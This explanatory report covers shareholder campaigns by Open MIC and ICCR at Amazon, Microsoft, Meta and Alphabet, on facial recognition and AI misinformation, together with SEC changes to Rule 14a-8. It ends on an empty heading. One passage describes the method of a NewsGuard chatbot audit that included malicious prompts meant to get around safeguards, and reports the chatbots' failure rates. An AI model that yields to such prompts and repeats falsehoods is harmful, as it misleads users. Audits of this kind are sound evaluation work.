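# Open MIC and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility: shareholder campaigns at technology companies

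## The two organisations and how they bring a proposal to a vote

Open MIC (the Open Media and Information Companies Initiative) is a small nonprofit that helps investors press technology companies over the social effects of their products. It works mainly through shareholder proposals, also called resolutions, which are usually non-binding requests that a company puts to a vote at its annual meeting. Some of the investors who file these proposals belong to the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a New York coalition of faith-based and other institutional investors. Both groups depend on Rule 14a-8, the US securities rule that requires companies to print qualifying shareholder proposals in their voting materials. In September 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to abolish the rule.

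### Open MIC

Michael Connor co-founded Open MIC in 2007 and became its director. He had been a reporter for The Wall Street Journal and a correspondent for ABC News. Personal Democracy's speaker profile, *Michael Connor*, lists the group's early subjects as net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), data privacy, government surveillance, and big data and civil rights. According to Open MIC, one early resolution won 30% of the vote at the telephone company CenturyTel and 9.2% at the internet provider EarthLink.

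Connor led the group for eighteen years. On 15 December 2025 Open MIC (2025) announced that Audrey Mocle, deputy director since 2022, would take over and that Connor would stay on as senior adviser and project director. Mocle is a Toronto attorney who used to carry out human rights impact assessments, which study how a company's products and dealings affect people's rights. She also ran the human rights programme at the Royal Bank of Canada. The group now works on AI and workers' rights, data privacy, AI-enabled disinformation, the environmental effects of data centres, and AI with both civilian and military uses.

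Open MIC is a fiscally sponsored project, meaning that an established charity receives its donations and is responsible for its accounts. The sponsors are Global Impact, a tax-exempt organisation in the US, and Global Impact Canada. Open MIC's *Partners & Funders* page lists the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation among its backers. Foundations often own shares as well as giving grants, so a funder can also file shareholder proposals. Nathan Cummings led a 2026 proposal on AI at the credit bureau Equifax, and Open MIC joined it.

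### ICCR, and whether Open MIC belongs to it

ICCR is older and far larger than Open MIC. It was founded in 1971. Its members include over 300 institutional investors with more than $4 trillion in managed assets, according to the World Economic Forum's profile page, *Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility*. That total includes large asset managers such as Schroders and Legal & General, so it is a poor measure of the assets behind any one proposal. Members file the proposals, and ICCR publishes an annual guide to them. ICCR also defends the right to file, in Washington and sometimes in court.

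Open MIC, whose website calls ICCR a partner, is also a member of the coalition. ICCR's *Member Directory* lists it as an Affiliate, one of three membership levels alongside Faith-Based and Associate. The directory also includes several investors that Open MIC lists as partners: Arjuna Capital, Azzad Asset Management and, through a regional coalition, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood. Vancity Investment Management, which led a 2026 proposal on AI misinformation at Alphabet, and the campaign group Ekō are also listed. The directory is undated and shows only current membership, which may have been different when a given proposal was filed.

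### From research to filing

Open MIC led a proposal that CVS Health received for its 2026 meeting, about the company's defences against cyber-attacks that use AI.

The first stage is research, which requires no shares. Open MIC says it talks to researchers, community organisers, elected officials and technology policy specialists to find out where a company's conduct causes harm, then works out what investors could do about it. The next stage is drafting. Rule 14a-8 allows 500 words for the request and the argument together, so most proposals ask for something compact, typically a report. The report might be a human rights impact assessment, or it might cover customer due diligence, which means checking who buys a product and whether they may use it to violate rights. Customer due diligence is a central concern in the proposals on surveillance technology at Amazon and Microsoft.

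Then someone has to own the stock. The rule has three ownership thresholds, and a filer must meet one of them:

- at least $2,000 of the company's shares, held for three years
- at least $15,000, held for two years
- at least $25,000, held for one year

Investors cannot combine their holdings to reach a threshold. They must also commit to keeping their shares until the meeting and offer the company times to talk.

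Open MIC can find an eligible shareholder and supply the text of a proposal. With a signed authorisation, it can also submit the proposal and negotiate as that shareholder's representative. It cannot make a shareholder eligible, and it cannot file alone unless it holds enough stock itself. ICCR's *2026 Proxy Resolutions and Voting Guide* (2026) names Open MIC as lead filer at CVS, at Nvidia (on the company's reasons for military sales) and at Salesforce (on dual-use and defence technologies), and as co-filer at Equifax. The guide does not record whose shares qualified, so it is unclear whether Open MIC owned them or acted for an owner.

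The lead filer is the shareholder that submits a proposal and negotiates over it. Co-filers formally join the submission, and each must qualify separately. At CVS the co-filers were Mercy Investment Services and the Benedictine Sisters of Boerne, Texas, both listed in ICCR's directory.

### From the company's reply to the vote

Companies often respond by asking for a meeting. If the two sides reach a withdrawal agreement, the filers drop the proposal in return for a company commitment, and shareholders never vote on it. Open MIC can take part in the talks and suggest terms, but the filers decide whether to withdraw. The CVS proposal ended this way. ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change* (2026) reports that the company agreed to expand its disclosure on AI and to take further steps towards adequate cybersecurity and AI expertise on its board. This summary comes from the filers' side, and the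 word "expand" leaves CVS considerable discretion over how much more to disclose.

If there is no settlement, the company either prints the proposal or tries to exclude it. The rule permits exclusion on several grounds, including that the subject is ordinary business for managers to decide, that the company has already substantially done what the proposal asks, or that the request is improper under state law. It also permits exclusion for technical defects, but the company must first point out any that the filer could fix. To exclude a proposal, a company must notify the SEC and the filer at least 80 calendar days before it files its voting materials, as Patomak's *A New Chapter for Shareholder Proposals* explains. Traditionally, the company attached a no-action request, which asked SEC staff to agree not to object to the exclusion. Open MIC can help a filer answer the company's arguments,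 but any decision to go to court is up to the shareholder.

A proposal that survives goes into the proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will be voting on. The board may include a statement opposing the proposal, and nearly always does. Under the rule, the filer gets an advance copy of the board's statement but no space to reply.

The usual reply is an exempt solicitation, a public letter urging other shareholders to vote a certain way without asking for their proxies (authority to cast their votes). Open MIC can write and circulate these letters. But since late January 2026, SEC staff have objected when a shareholder with less than $5 million of the company's stock files notice of such a letter on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. As ICCR points out, that shuts out the vast majority of shareholders. They can still send the letter to other investors or post it on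 a website, where fewer fund managers are likely to see it.

The filer, or a representative qualified under state law, must present the proposal at the meeting. If neither appears and there is no good cause for the absence, the company may exclude that filer's proposals for the next two calendar years. Open MIC's staff can speak if the filer appoints them, but only shareholders can vote.

Even a majority vote seldom binds the board, so the percentage matters mostly as pressure and for whether the proposal can be filed again. A company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as an earlier one if the latest vote was within the past three years and support in that vote was too low. The minimum is 5% if the subject has been voted on once in the past five years, 15% if twice, and 25% if three or more times. The count does not restart when a different shareholder files the proposal.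 Under today's rule, Open MIC's early results at CenturyTel and EarthLink would both have met the 5% threshold, but only CenturyTel's would have met the 15% and 25% thresholds.

These thresholds are harder to reach at companies with multi-class shares, where some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. If insiders cast 60% of all votes and oppose a proposal, it needs 62.5% of the remaining votes to reach 25% overall. Campaigners therefore like to quote the independent vote, an estimate of support that excludes insiders' votes, although the refiling test uses the overall vote.

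### The SEC stops refereeing

For decades, companies that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal sent SEC staff a no-action request. The staff read the company's case and the filer's answer, then gave their view. Companies typically left a proposal out only once the staff had agreed, according to the law firm Jones Day's briefing *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process for 2026 Proxy Season* (2025).

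On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop giving substantive answers to no-action requests, except where a company argued that a proposal was improper under state law. A company could still obtain a letter of "no objection" just by stating without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal, according to the law firm McDermott's *SEC steps back from the shareholder proposal game*. In August 2026 the staff stopped responding to no-action requests entirely, including those based on state law. Companies must still give notice of the proposals they intend to exclude, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026).

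Allowing companies to decide for themselves whether to exclude proposals raised the fear that they would exclude far more. ICCR's members filed 436 proposals for the 2026 season. Companies excluded 97 of these (about 22%) on their own authority, and 256 went to a vote. Filers withdrew 58 after reaching agreements and 15 for other reasons, and 10 were still awaiting a result when ICCR published its recap. The recap gives no exclusion figure for 2025, so it doesn't show whether exclusions rose.

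Companies in general, however, appear to have excluded fewer proposals. Reuters figures in IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* show that 66% of known proposals had reached company voting materials by 15 June 2026, up from 59% a year earlier. That share also rises when filers withdraw fewer proposals, but *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, states that companies excluded fewer and attributes this to the change at the SEC.

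Fear of litigation seems the most likely reason. A staff letter had given companies some legal protection, and without one an exclusion was easier to challenge in court. Shareholders brought six federal lawsuits over exclusions that season, and five ended in their favour. For example, four New York City pension funds sued AT&T over a proposal on workforce diversity, and the company quickly settled and let the vote go ahead. The threat of a lawsuit helps pension funds more than convents, which are less able to afford lawyers.

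ICCR's totals also cover much more than technology. Of the 436 proposals, 255 were on corporate governance, and one member, Chevedden Corporate Governance, filed most of the governance proposals. Average support rose from 20.18% to 27.40%, which ICCR attributes mainly to higher votes on governance. Human rights and worker rights, the category that includes most of the proposals on technology, had 43 filings.

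### The proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to rescind the rule. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, its chairman, Atkins (2026), argues that corporate governance belongs to the states and that Congress never authorised the SEC to decide which matters are a proper subject for a shareholder vote. Atkins says that revising the ownership thresholds or the grounds for exclusion would not solve this, because the SEC would still be making judgments that belong to state law. Atkins denies any wish to silence shareholders, saying that proposals could continue under state law and company bylaws, and that states competing to attract companies would have a reason to devise sensible systems of their own. The SEC's fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), adds a policy argument that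 experience has not borne out many of the original justifications for the rule, or has made them less compelling.

ICCR's chief executive, Josh Zinner, replied the same day. In *ICCR Responds to the SEC's Proposal to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (Wokaty, 2026), Zinner calls the plan "an attack on the fundamental rights of shareholders". Zinner mainly argues that investors have used the process for more than fifty years to open a constructive dialogue with companies, and that many policies they first requested are now considered best practice.

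ICCR and Atkins are mostly addressing different questions. A record of productive dialogue may show that the rule is useful, but not that the SEC had the power to make it. ICCR does contest Atkins's legal claim elsewhere, in its 2026 guide, which describes the right to file as one that Congress mandated. The legal disagreement is over Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets the SEC regulate how companies and others solicit shareholders' votes. Atkins denies that this power extends to making a company carry its shareholders' proposals.

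Zinner has the stronger practical case, because the alternatives under state law look weak. The shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026) notes in *Lobby Day* that boards can often change bylaws without a shareholder vote. Atkins expects that more shareholders may send out their own voting materials, but a religious order with a few thousand dollars of stock could hardly afford to. A companion amendment to Rule 14a-4 would let managers use the proxies they collect to vote as they see fit on proposals missing from the company's card, unless a shareholder ticks a box to prevent it.

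The SEC estimates that rescinding the rule would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but it puts no dollar value on any of the rule's benefits. McRitchie objects to the omission and cites research that associates the passing of a governance proposal with an abnormal return of 1.3%. His objection to the SEC's arithmetic is fair, but the research is weaker support for proposals like Open MIC's, which mostly concern human rights and seldom pass.

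The comment period closed on 20 November 2026. As of 1 December the SEC had not held a final vote, so Rule 14a-8 remained in force, though McRitchie warns that a vote could come before the 2027 annual meeting season. Experts cited in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) say lawsuits could then challenge the rescission and put it on hold. Investors are still filing proposals. On 3 December a group of them announced new ones on drug pricing at five pharmaceutical companies (Wokaty, 2026, *Affordability Crisis Prompts Shareholders to Press Pharma Companies for Greater Details*). It is unclear whether the current rule would still protect proposals already submitted if the SEC rescinds it this winter. McRitchie is asking Congress to press for that protection.

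## Surveillance technology sold to governments: Amazon and Microsoft

Rekognition, an Amazon cloud service launched in 2016, identifies people, objects and text in images and video. Broadcasters can use it to identify public figures at live events, and police can search jail booking photos for suspects. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2019) lists a sheriff's office in Oregon and the city of Orlando as users. By then the FBI was testing the service, and Amazon had pitched it to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants. Investors working with Open MIC wanted Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to governments, or at least to find out what harm it might do. Shareholders voted on their proposals and a related one on customers every year from 2019 to 2024.

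### A sales ban and a study

Amazon received two shareholder proposals on Rekognition in December 2018, for its May 2019 meeting. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic congregation, asked the board to prohibit sales of facial recognition to government agencies unless it concluded, from independent evidence, that the technology did not cause or contribute to violations of civil and human rights. Harrington Investments asked for an independent study of the threat to privacy and civil rights, the extent to which Amazon might sell the technology to repressive governments, and the financial risks. Its proposal allowed Amazon to continue sales during the study.

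Open MIC organised both proposals and helped to draft them, according to its *Amazon Faces Investor Pressure Over Facial Recognition*, but it filed neither. The Sisters worked through the Tri-State Coalition for Responsible Investment, a regional investor group that later became Investor Advocates for Social Justice. Their four co-filers were Azzad Asset Management, the Maryknoll Sisters, the Sisters of St. Francis Charitable Trust and the Sisters of St. Francis of Philadelphia. ICCR's *Shareholders to present slate of proposals at Amazon annual meeting* lists Open MIC and Tri-State beside the sales ban, but the SEC's correspondence identifies the Sisters and John C. Harrington as the proponents.

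When the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2019) asked Amazon for a response, it described the filers of the sales ban proposal as ICCR members, which is good evidence from the time that they were. It is less clear whether Harrington was a member. ICCR promoted the study proposal and later published its text with Harrington as lead filer, but in 2019 it said only that "many" of the investors with proposals at Amazon were members.

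### The evidence and Amazon's rebuttal

The filers relied heavily on a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5% of Congress, with people who had been arrested. Open MIC's *Shareholders Press Amazon to Stop Selling Racially Biased Surveillance Tech to Government* reports a higher error rate among members of colour. In a later ACLU test, it falsely matched one in five California lawmakers, and MIT researchers found that Rekognition was far more likely to misidentify women and people with dark skin than white men.

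Amazon disputed this research. *Amazon must allow proposals on facial recognition technology and hate speech* (Nelson, 2019) reports that Amazon vice president Michael Punke suggested that outside groups that got false results may have used the service incorrectly. Punke said police should act only on matches with 99% confidence, have a person review them, and treat them as one factor in an investigation. Another executive, Matt Wood, said there were no reports of police misusing Rekognition, and compared a ban to stopping people from buying computers because a computer can do harm. The board added that Amazon's acceptable use policy already prohibited illegal and harmful uses.

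Punke had a fair technical point, since a stricter confidence setting should produce fewer false matches. But the setting protects people only if the police use it, and Amazon had little idea whether they did. Connor presented the study proposal at the 2020 meeting on Harrington's behalf and said Amazon had acknowledged that it did not audit Rekognition's customers. Connor also quoted Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, on police use of facial recognition: "I don't think we know the total number of police departments". Amazon had received no complaints about its police customers, but that proves little if it couldn't count them.

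The filers showed that Rekognition made mistakes and that police had access to it, but they did not document a wrongful arrest caused by Amazon's software. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2021) cites Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police held for 30 hours after a false match, but does not attribute the match to Rekognition. The filers' other main argument was that even accurate facial recognition could be just as dangerous in government hands, because it would let the authorities track protesters, immigrants and religious minorities on a previously impossible scale.

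### Why the SEC let shareholders vote

Amazon asked SEC staff for permission to leave out both proposals, but the staff refused on 28 March 2019. Amazon asked again the next day, arguing in part that Congress should settle policy on facial recognition. On 3 April Murphy (2019), an associate director at the SEC, replied that the staff saw no reason to reconsider and would not refer the matter to the commissioners.

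Amazon had given three grounds for exclusion, which Nelson sets out along with the filers' answers:

- **Economic relevance.** A company may exclude a proposal that is not significantly related to its business, with 5% of assets, earnings and sales as the yardstick. Amazon said Rekognition was one of 165 cloud services and fell below those levels. The filers answered that distrust of Rekognition could spread to Alexa and other products.
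- **Ordinary business.** Amazon argued that the proposals were about possible misuse by customers, which its user agreements prohibited, so they raised no policy issue closely enough tied to the company. The filers pointed to the public controversy, and to Amazon's own call for regulation, as signs that the issue went beyond everyday management.
- **Duplication.** Amazon said Harrington's proposal repeated the Sisters', which had arrived earlier. The filers replied that stopping sales and disclosing risks were different requests.

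The staff accepted none of Amazon's three grounds. Their decision gave shareholders a vote on Rekognition, but the staff took no position on whether the technology was dangerous. Their refusal to treat the proposals as duplicates mattered most, because Amazon had planned to print only the sales ban proposal if it lost on the other grounds, and that proposal won very little support.

### The votes

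The percentages below are votes for a proposal divided by the total votes for and against it, excluding abstentions. A dash means the proposal was not on the ballot.

| Meeting | Stop government sales | Independent study | Customer due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.5% | 28.2% | – |
| 2020 | – | 32.0% | 32.1% |
| 2021 | – | 34.3% | 35.3% |
| 2022 | – | 40.7% | 40.3% |
| 2023 | – | 37.5% | on the ballot |
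| 2024 | – | 19.1% | 16.8% |
| 2025 | – | – | – |
| 2026 | – | – | excluded |

The 2019 figures are based on share counts that GeekWire took from Amazon's regulatory filing, and SOC Investment Group (2020) calculated the 2020 figures from Amazon's filing for that year. The figures for 2021, 2022 and 2024 are based on the counts in Amazon's *Form 8-K* filings (2021, 2022, 2024). The 2023 figure comes from a database run by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network (PRI's *Rekognition*). The titles on the 2020 ballot were vague, but Connor presented the study as item 7, so item 6, on "customer use of certain technologies", was most likely the due diligence request.

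In 2019, Amazon shareholders were far more willing to ask for a report than to tell the company to give up government customers. The proposed sales ban also received less than the 3% of the vote that the rules then required for a subject to be brought back after one vote.

Amazon does not have multi-class shares, but its founder, Jeff Bezos, controlled about 16% of the stock in 2019. Open MIC's *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal* removes those shares from the count and puts support for the study at 37%. SOC Investment Group made a similar adjustment for insiders' shares in 2020 and got 40.3%.

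### Customer due diligence

The due diligence proposal covered much more than Rekognition. It asked for an independent report on how Amazon checks its customers and whether their use of its surveillance products, image-analysis tools or cloud services contributes to human rights violations. The filers compared this due diligence to banks' "know your customer" checks.

They were concerned about Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, which had partnerships with thousands of police and fire departments, and about cloud contracts with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Amazon was due to host a DHS database of iris scans, voiceprints and other biometric data on hundreds of millions of people. A report limited to Rekognition would not have covered Ring or the DHS contracts.

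The Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood led the proposal in 2021 and 2022, with Investor Advocates for Social Justice acting for them. Eight other investors joined them for the 2021 vote: American Baptist Home Mission Societies, Friends Fiduciary, the Maryknoll Sisters, the Dutch asset manager Robeco, the Sisters of Charity of St. Elizabeth, the Sisters of St. Dominic of Amityville, the Sisters of St. Francis of Philadelphia and the Unitarian Universalist Association. ICCR and Open MIC each published the text of the proposal.

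Amazon's board opposed the request, citing its contract terms and a channel for outsiders to report abuse. The Sisters replied that people rarely know when police have run their face through Rekognition, so they can hardly report it. They also asked how Amazon would detect a breach of its terms without monitoring customers. Both objections were reasonable, and Amazon's stated safeguards did not address them.

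### Who can claim credit for the moratorium

On 10 June 2020 Amazon barred police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations for one year. Twelve days earlier, it had published the results of its annual meeting, including 32% support for the study.

The protests against police violence explain the timing much better than the vote does. Explaining its vote for the study in PRI's database, the European asset manager Candriam noted that Amazon acted after police had used facial recognition on Black Lives Matter protesters and other large technology companies had made similar moves. IBM stopped offering the software, and Microsoft banned sales to police until there was a federal law. Harrington and its co-filers also wrote, in their proposal for 2021, which ICCR's *Rekognition* reproduces, that Amazon acted "in the face of a growing movement against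 police brutality".

Civil rights groups and Amazon employees put pressure on the company months before the first shareholder proposal. The ACLU and other groups wrote to Amazon in May 2018, and 450 employees signed a letter of protest after the company tried to sell Rekognition to ICE that June. In April 2019, 25 prominent AI researchers, including a Turing Award winner, called on Amazon to stop selling the service to governments. The shareholders who filed proposals used all of this in their arguments, so their influence is hard to separate from that of the people they cited.

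Another reason for caution is that the moratorium resembled a narrow version of the sales ban, which shareholders had rejected with 97.5% of votes against. The request that attracted support was for a study, which Harrington was still seeking in 2024.

Still, the votes probably had some effect. Employees and protesters could embarrass Amazon, but investors could make its board respond in writing every year, and by 2020 about a third of the votes on this subject were going against the board. That may have made a pause easier to justify once the protests began, though there is no direct evidence that it changed the decision.

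Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely in 2021. The filers still described it as indefinite in their text for the 2024 meeting, in PRI's *Report on Customer Due Diligence at AMAZON.COM, INC*, and complained that Amazon had not explained how police could use Rekognition outside criminal investigations. Harrington's proposal for the same meeting, published by ICCR (2024), added that it was unclear whether the moratorium covered any government agency besides the police. Connor had called for this wider coverage after the 2021 vote, saying in Open MIC's *Shareholders’ ESG Proposals Make Significant Gains at Amazon* that the company should bar all government agencies and all law enforcement, anywhere in the world. The moratorium doesn't stop Ring from adding its own facial recognition, which Ring has since announced it will do.

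### Falling support and exclusion

Between 2022 and 2024, support for the study fell by more than half, and support for the due diligence request fell even further. This was partly because support for shareholder proposals declined more widely. At Amazon, the vote for a report on packaging dropped from 48.9% to 28.6% over the same two years, and the vote for more disclosure on lobbying dropped from 47.3% to 29.7%. The surveillance proposals lost a larger share of their support than either of these proposals.

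Some investors may have decided that Amazon had done enough. AllianceBernstein (2023), a large asset manager, backed the Rekognition study but voted against the due diligence proposal a year later, saying the company's recent actions "largely address" it. The 2024 due diligence proposal also dwelt on Israel's use of Amazon's cloud, and its language about apartheid and war crimes may have put off some shareholders, though the vote totals cannot show how much that mattered.

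For the 2026 meeting, American Baptist Home Mission Societies, which had also filed the 2024 due diligence proposal, asked Amazon to report on whether its sales of AI and cloud services matched its own principles for responsible AI. The proposal focused on contracts with Israel and DHS. Amazon excluded it as a repeat of earlier proposals, the last of which had won 16.8% of the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026). A proposal that has been voted on three times now needs 25% to be resubmitted. The threshold was previously 10%, according to *Resolution Rejections* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026), so the 2024 result would have been enough under the old rule.

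SEC staff had by then stopped judging most exclusions, but that probably made little difference, because Grogan-Fenn thinks they might well have agreed with Amazon anyway. The filers then campaigned against some of Amazon's directors. In April 2026 American Baptist Home Mission Societies, Investor Advocates for Social Justice, SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and the United for Respect Education Fund urged shareholders to vote against four board members over Amazon's exclusion of proposals, and ICCR hosted a briefing for investors. None of the four shareholder proposals on that year's ballot was about surveillance.

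### Microsoft

Microsoft accepted limits on facial recognition earlier than Amazon. Its president, Brad Smith, called for government regulation in 2018, and in April 2019 news outlets reported that the company had turned down a sale to a California law enforcement agency over human rights concerns. The Sisters cited both when they argued that Amazon lagged behind its peers. After banning sales to police in 2020, Microsoft announced that it would remove some facial recognition features from its AI service.

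Microsoft was also more willing than Amazon to negotiate with investors. In 2021 filers withdrew a proposal after Microsoft agreed to an independent human rights impact assessment. Harrington brought a comparable request to a vote six times at Amazon without getting the study. One reason for the difference is that Microsoft had already publicly conceded that the technology needed restraint. A separate campaign over Microsoft's lobbying also produced an agreement.

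Microsoft published the assessment, but Open MIC considered it inadequate. Withdrawal agreements carry this risk because filers give up their vote in exchange for a study that does not yet exist. If the study disappoints them, their main recourse is to file again for the next annual meeting.

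## Misinformation from generative AI: Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet

Generative AI produces text, images and video on request, and some of what it produces is false. In 2023 Open MIC and three partners began asking the companies that sell generative AI to report on the harm those falsehoods could do. Microsoft's shareholders voted on the request that December, followed by Meta's in May 2024 and those of Alphabet, which owns Google, in June 2024. Alphabet's shareholders voted on a revised version on 5 June 2026. Shareholders rejected the request all four times, and support at Alphabet fell by almost half between 2024 and 2026.

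### Who filed the proposals

Arjuna Capital was the lead filer at Microsoft, with Azzad Asset Management, Ekō and Open MIC as co-filers, according to Open MIC's *Artificial Intelligence*. Krist Novoselic, the former Nirvana bassist and a long-time shareholder, spoke for the proposal at the meeting (Fortune, 2024). The proposal won 21.2% of the vote, according to PRI's *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*. Its supporters included Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the New York City Comptroller's office and CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund.

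Arjuna, Open MIC and Ekō filed together at Meta and Alphabet in 2024, but accounts differ over who led. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) names Open MIC as the filer and Arjuna and Ekō as co-filers. Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) names Arjuna as lead filer, acting for shareholder Stephen Schewel. Alphabet's account is better evidence for its own meeting because the company received the paperwork. For Meta, Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *2024 Tech Proposals* (2024) lists Arjuna and Open MIC as joint leads.

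The same three groups refiled the proposal at Microsoft in July 2024, ahead of its December meeting. They filed no AI proposal at Alphabet in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) names the filers of that year's three AI proposals as Inspire Investing, the Shareholder Association for Research & Education and the National Legal and Policy Center. Open MIC instead supported a proposal from Trillium Asset Management and Zevin Asset Management that asked how Alphabet would meet its 2030 climate goals while its data centres used more and more electricity. That proposal won about 8% of the vote.

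Vancity Investment Management, based in Vancouver, filed the misinformation proposal at Alphabet in 2026 with Open MIC's support. Alphabet's proxy statement lists no other filer.

Arjuna, Azzad, Ekō, Vancity and Open MIC are all in ICCR's current directory, but ICCR itself filed none of these proposals. Its clearest contribution was publicity in 2024 through its initiative, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights. Open MIC and a few investors did most of the drafting, filing and campaigning.

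### From a company report to an outside assessment

The first proposal asked Microsoft's board to report annually on the risks of misinformation and disinformation (falsehoods spread deliberately) that the company's AI helped to create or spread. The report was to cover what Microsoft would do about the harm and how well that worked. At Meta and Alphabet, the filers asked only about generative AI. They requested a report on the risks "to the Company's operations and finances, and to public welfare", and also asked how each company would measure its progress.

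Vancity asked Alphabet's board to "commission a third-party assessment" of what more the company could do about false information, and to give shareholders a summary. This assessment would have been done once and would have started from the assumption that there was more to do, whereas the 2024 proposal would have had Alphabet assess itself every year.

The new request was also broader than its title, covering "false information on the platform" whether or not AI had produced it. It suggested using people, algorithms and whistleblowers to "detect and eliminate" this information. Vancity's supporting argument was all about AI, but an investor worried about censorship could have read the request itself as a call for Google to remove more content.

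### The financial argument

The filers' most specific argument concerned legal liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law, protects internet companies from liability for much of what their users post. The 2024 proposals cited legal experts who doubted that it would also cover text written by a company's own AI. If they are right, a company could face a defamation lawsuit over something its chatbot wrote, even if Section 230 would have protected it had a user posted the same words.

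In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), Vancity could cite actual disputes. Plaintiffs had sued Google over its AI in Delaware, Minnesota and Washington, and a Brazilian court had ordered the company to pay damages. In October 2025 Google withdrew its Gemma model from AI Studio, a platform for developers, after a US senator said the model had invented criminal allegations about her.

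None of this had visibly hurt Alphabet's finances. Its profit rose 32% in 2025, to $132.2 billion, and Vancity's own text mentions record quarterly revenue. The filers warned of future losses but did not estimate their size.

The campaigners also had an argument for investors who own shares in most large companies. If misinformation disrupts elections or public health, such an investor may lose money on other holdings even while Alphabet prospers. Open MIC had set out this reasoning in a 2022 comment to the Federal Trade Commission about data practices, and Trillium used it in a separate proposal on AI oversight at Alphabet's 2024 meeting. The misinformation proposals made the point more loosely, by referring to public welfare and, in 2026, to an "epistemic collapse" in which people can no longer tell what is true. A pension fund could therefore have a reason to vote yes even if false answers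 never cost Alphabet anything, though Alphabet's board has much less reason to agree because it is responsible for the results of one company.

### The companies' replies

Alphabet's board gave much the same reply in 2024 and 2026, calling an outside assessment unnecessary. It said the company already published its AI principles, set rules on what its models may generate, tested before launch, and reported publicly under European rules. In 2024 it also cited its election teams and a button in Gemini, Google's chatbot, that lets users check an answer against Google Search. In 2026 it added that staff had run more than 350 exercises the previous year to find weaknesses in its AI products. It also cited the FACTS Leaderboard, a set of factuality tests, and SynthID, an invisible watermark for AI-generated material.

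The board showed that Alphabet was taking some measures, but didn't answer Vancity's question about whether they were enough. It conceded that language models "occasionally" get things wrong, but gave no error rate for any product. It also didn't mention AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with Google's search results, although Vancity had stressed how many people rely on them. A watermark would be little help with these summaries, because it shows where content came from, not whether it is true.

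Meta's board also urged shareholders to vote no. After its 2023 vote, Microsoft went further than Meta or Alphabet by publishing an annual Responsible AI Transparency Report. Open MIC says the report partly met the proposal's requests and included some metrics. This is the closest the campaign has come to getting what it asked for, although the timing alone doesn't show that the vote prompted the report.

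### Where the 17% figure comes from

Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026), a press release from February, states that Google's "Gemini search overview" spreads false claims nearly 17% of the time. After the vote, Open MIC repeated the figure and applied it to AI Overviews, although the figure comes from a study of chatbots.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports an audit of ten chatbots in August 2025. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information sources, included Gemini but not AI Overviews. Euronews (2025) explains the method. The testers took ten false claims and put each one to the chatbots in three ways:

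- a neutral prompt
- a leading prompt that assumed the claim was true
- a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards

That makes 30 prompts for each chatbot. The Decoder reports a score of 16.67% for Gemini, which would be five failures. One failure more or fewer would have changed the score by over three percentage points. Gemini had the second-lowest failure rate of the ten chatbots, after Claude at 10%. The average was 35%, up from 18% a year earlier.

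The 17% is therefore Gemini's failure rate when testers confronted it with known falsehoods, in a test where a third of the prompts were attempts to make it fail. The figure doesn't measure how often Gemini is wrong in ordinary use, and it isn't an error rate for AI Overviews.

Vancity's proposal, which shareholders voted on, correctly attributes the number to Gemini. The mistake is in Open MIC's publicity, which also says that billions of people use the overviews daily, while the proposal cites two billion users a month.

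NewsGuard's study does support a narrower concern about chatbots that search the web. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted live web search. NewsGuard argues that they now pick up falsehoods that propagandists plant online. AI Overviews might have the same weakness, and an outside assessment could have tested for it.

### The Munich injunction

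In early June 2026 a regional court in Munich issued a temporary injunction that bars Google from spreading false claims about two local publishers through AI Overviews. According to Open MIC's *Google’s AI Misinformation Risk*, the court found that AI Overviews had wrongly associated the publishers with scams and subscription traps. Google's AI had confused them with other companies and made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources.

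The court, applying German law, treated the overviews as Google's own statements because the AI had generated new text instead of directing readers to other websites. The filers' argument about Section 230 is similar. If courts elsewhere reason the same way, Google will find it harder to blame its sources.

The case involves only two companies, however, so it cannot show how common such errors are. The injunction was not yet final in June 2026. Google said it was reviewing the decision and that "the overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate. That may be true, but with two billion users, even a small error rate would mean many false answers.

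### Calculating the independent vote

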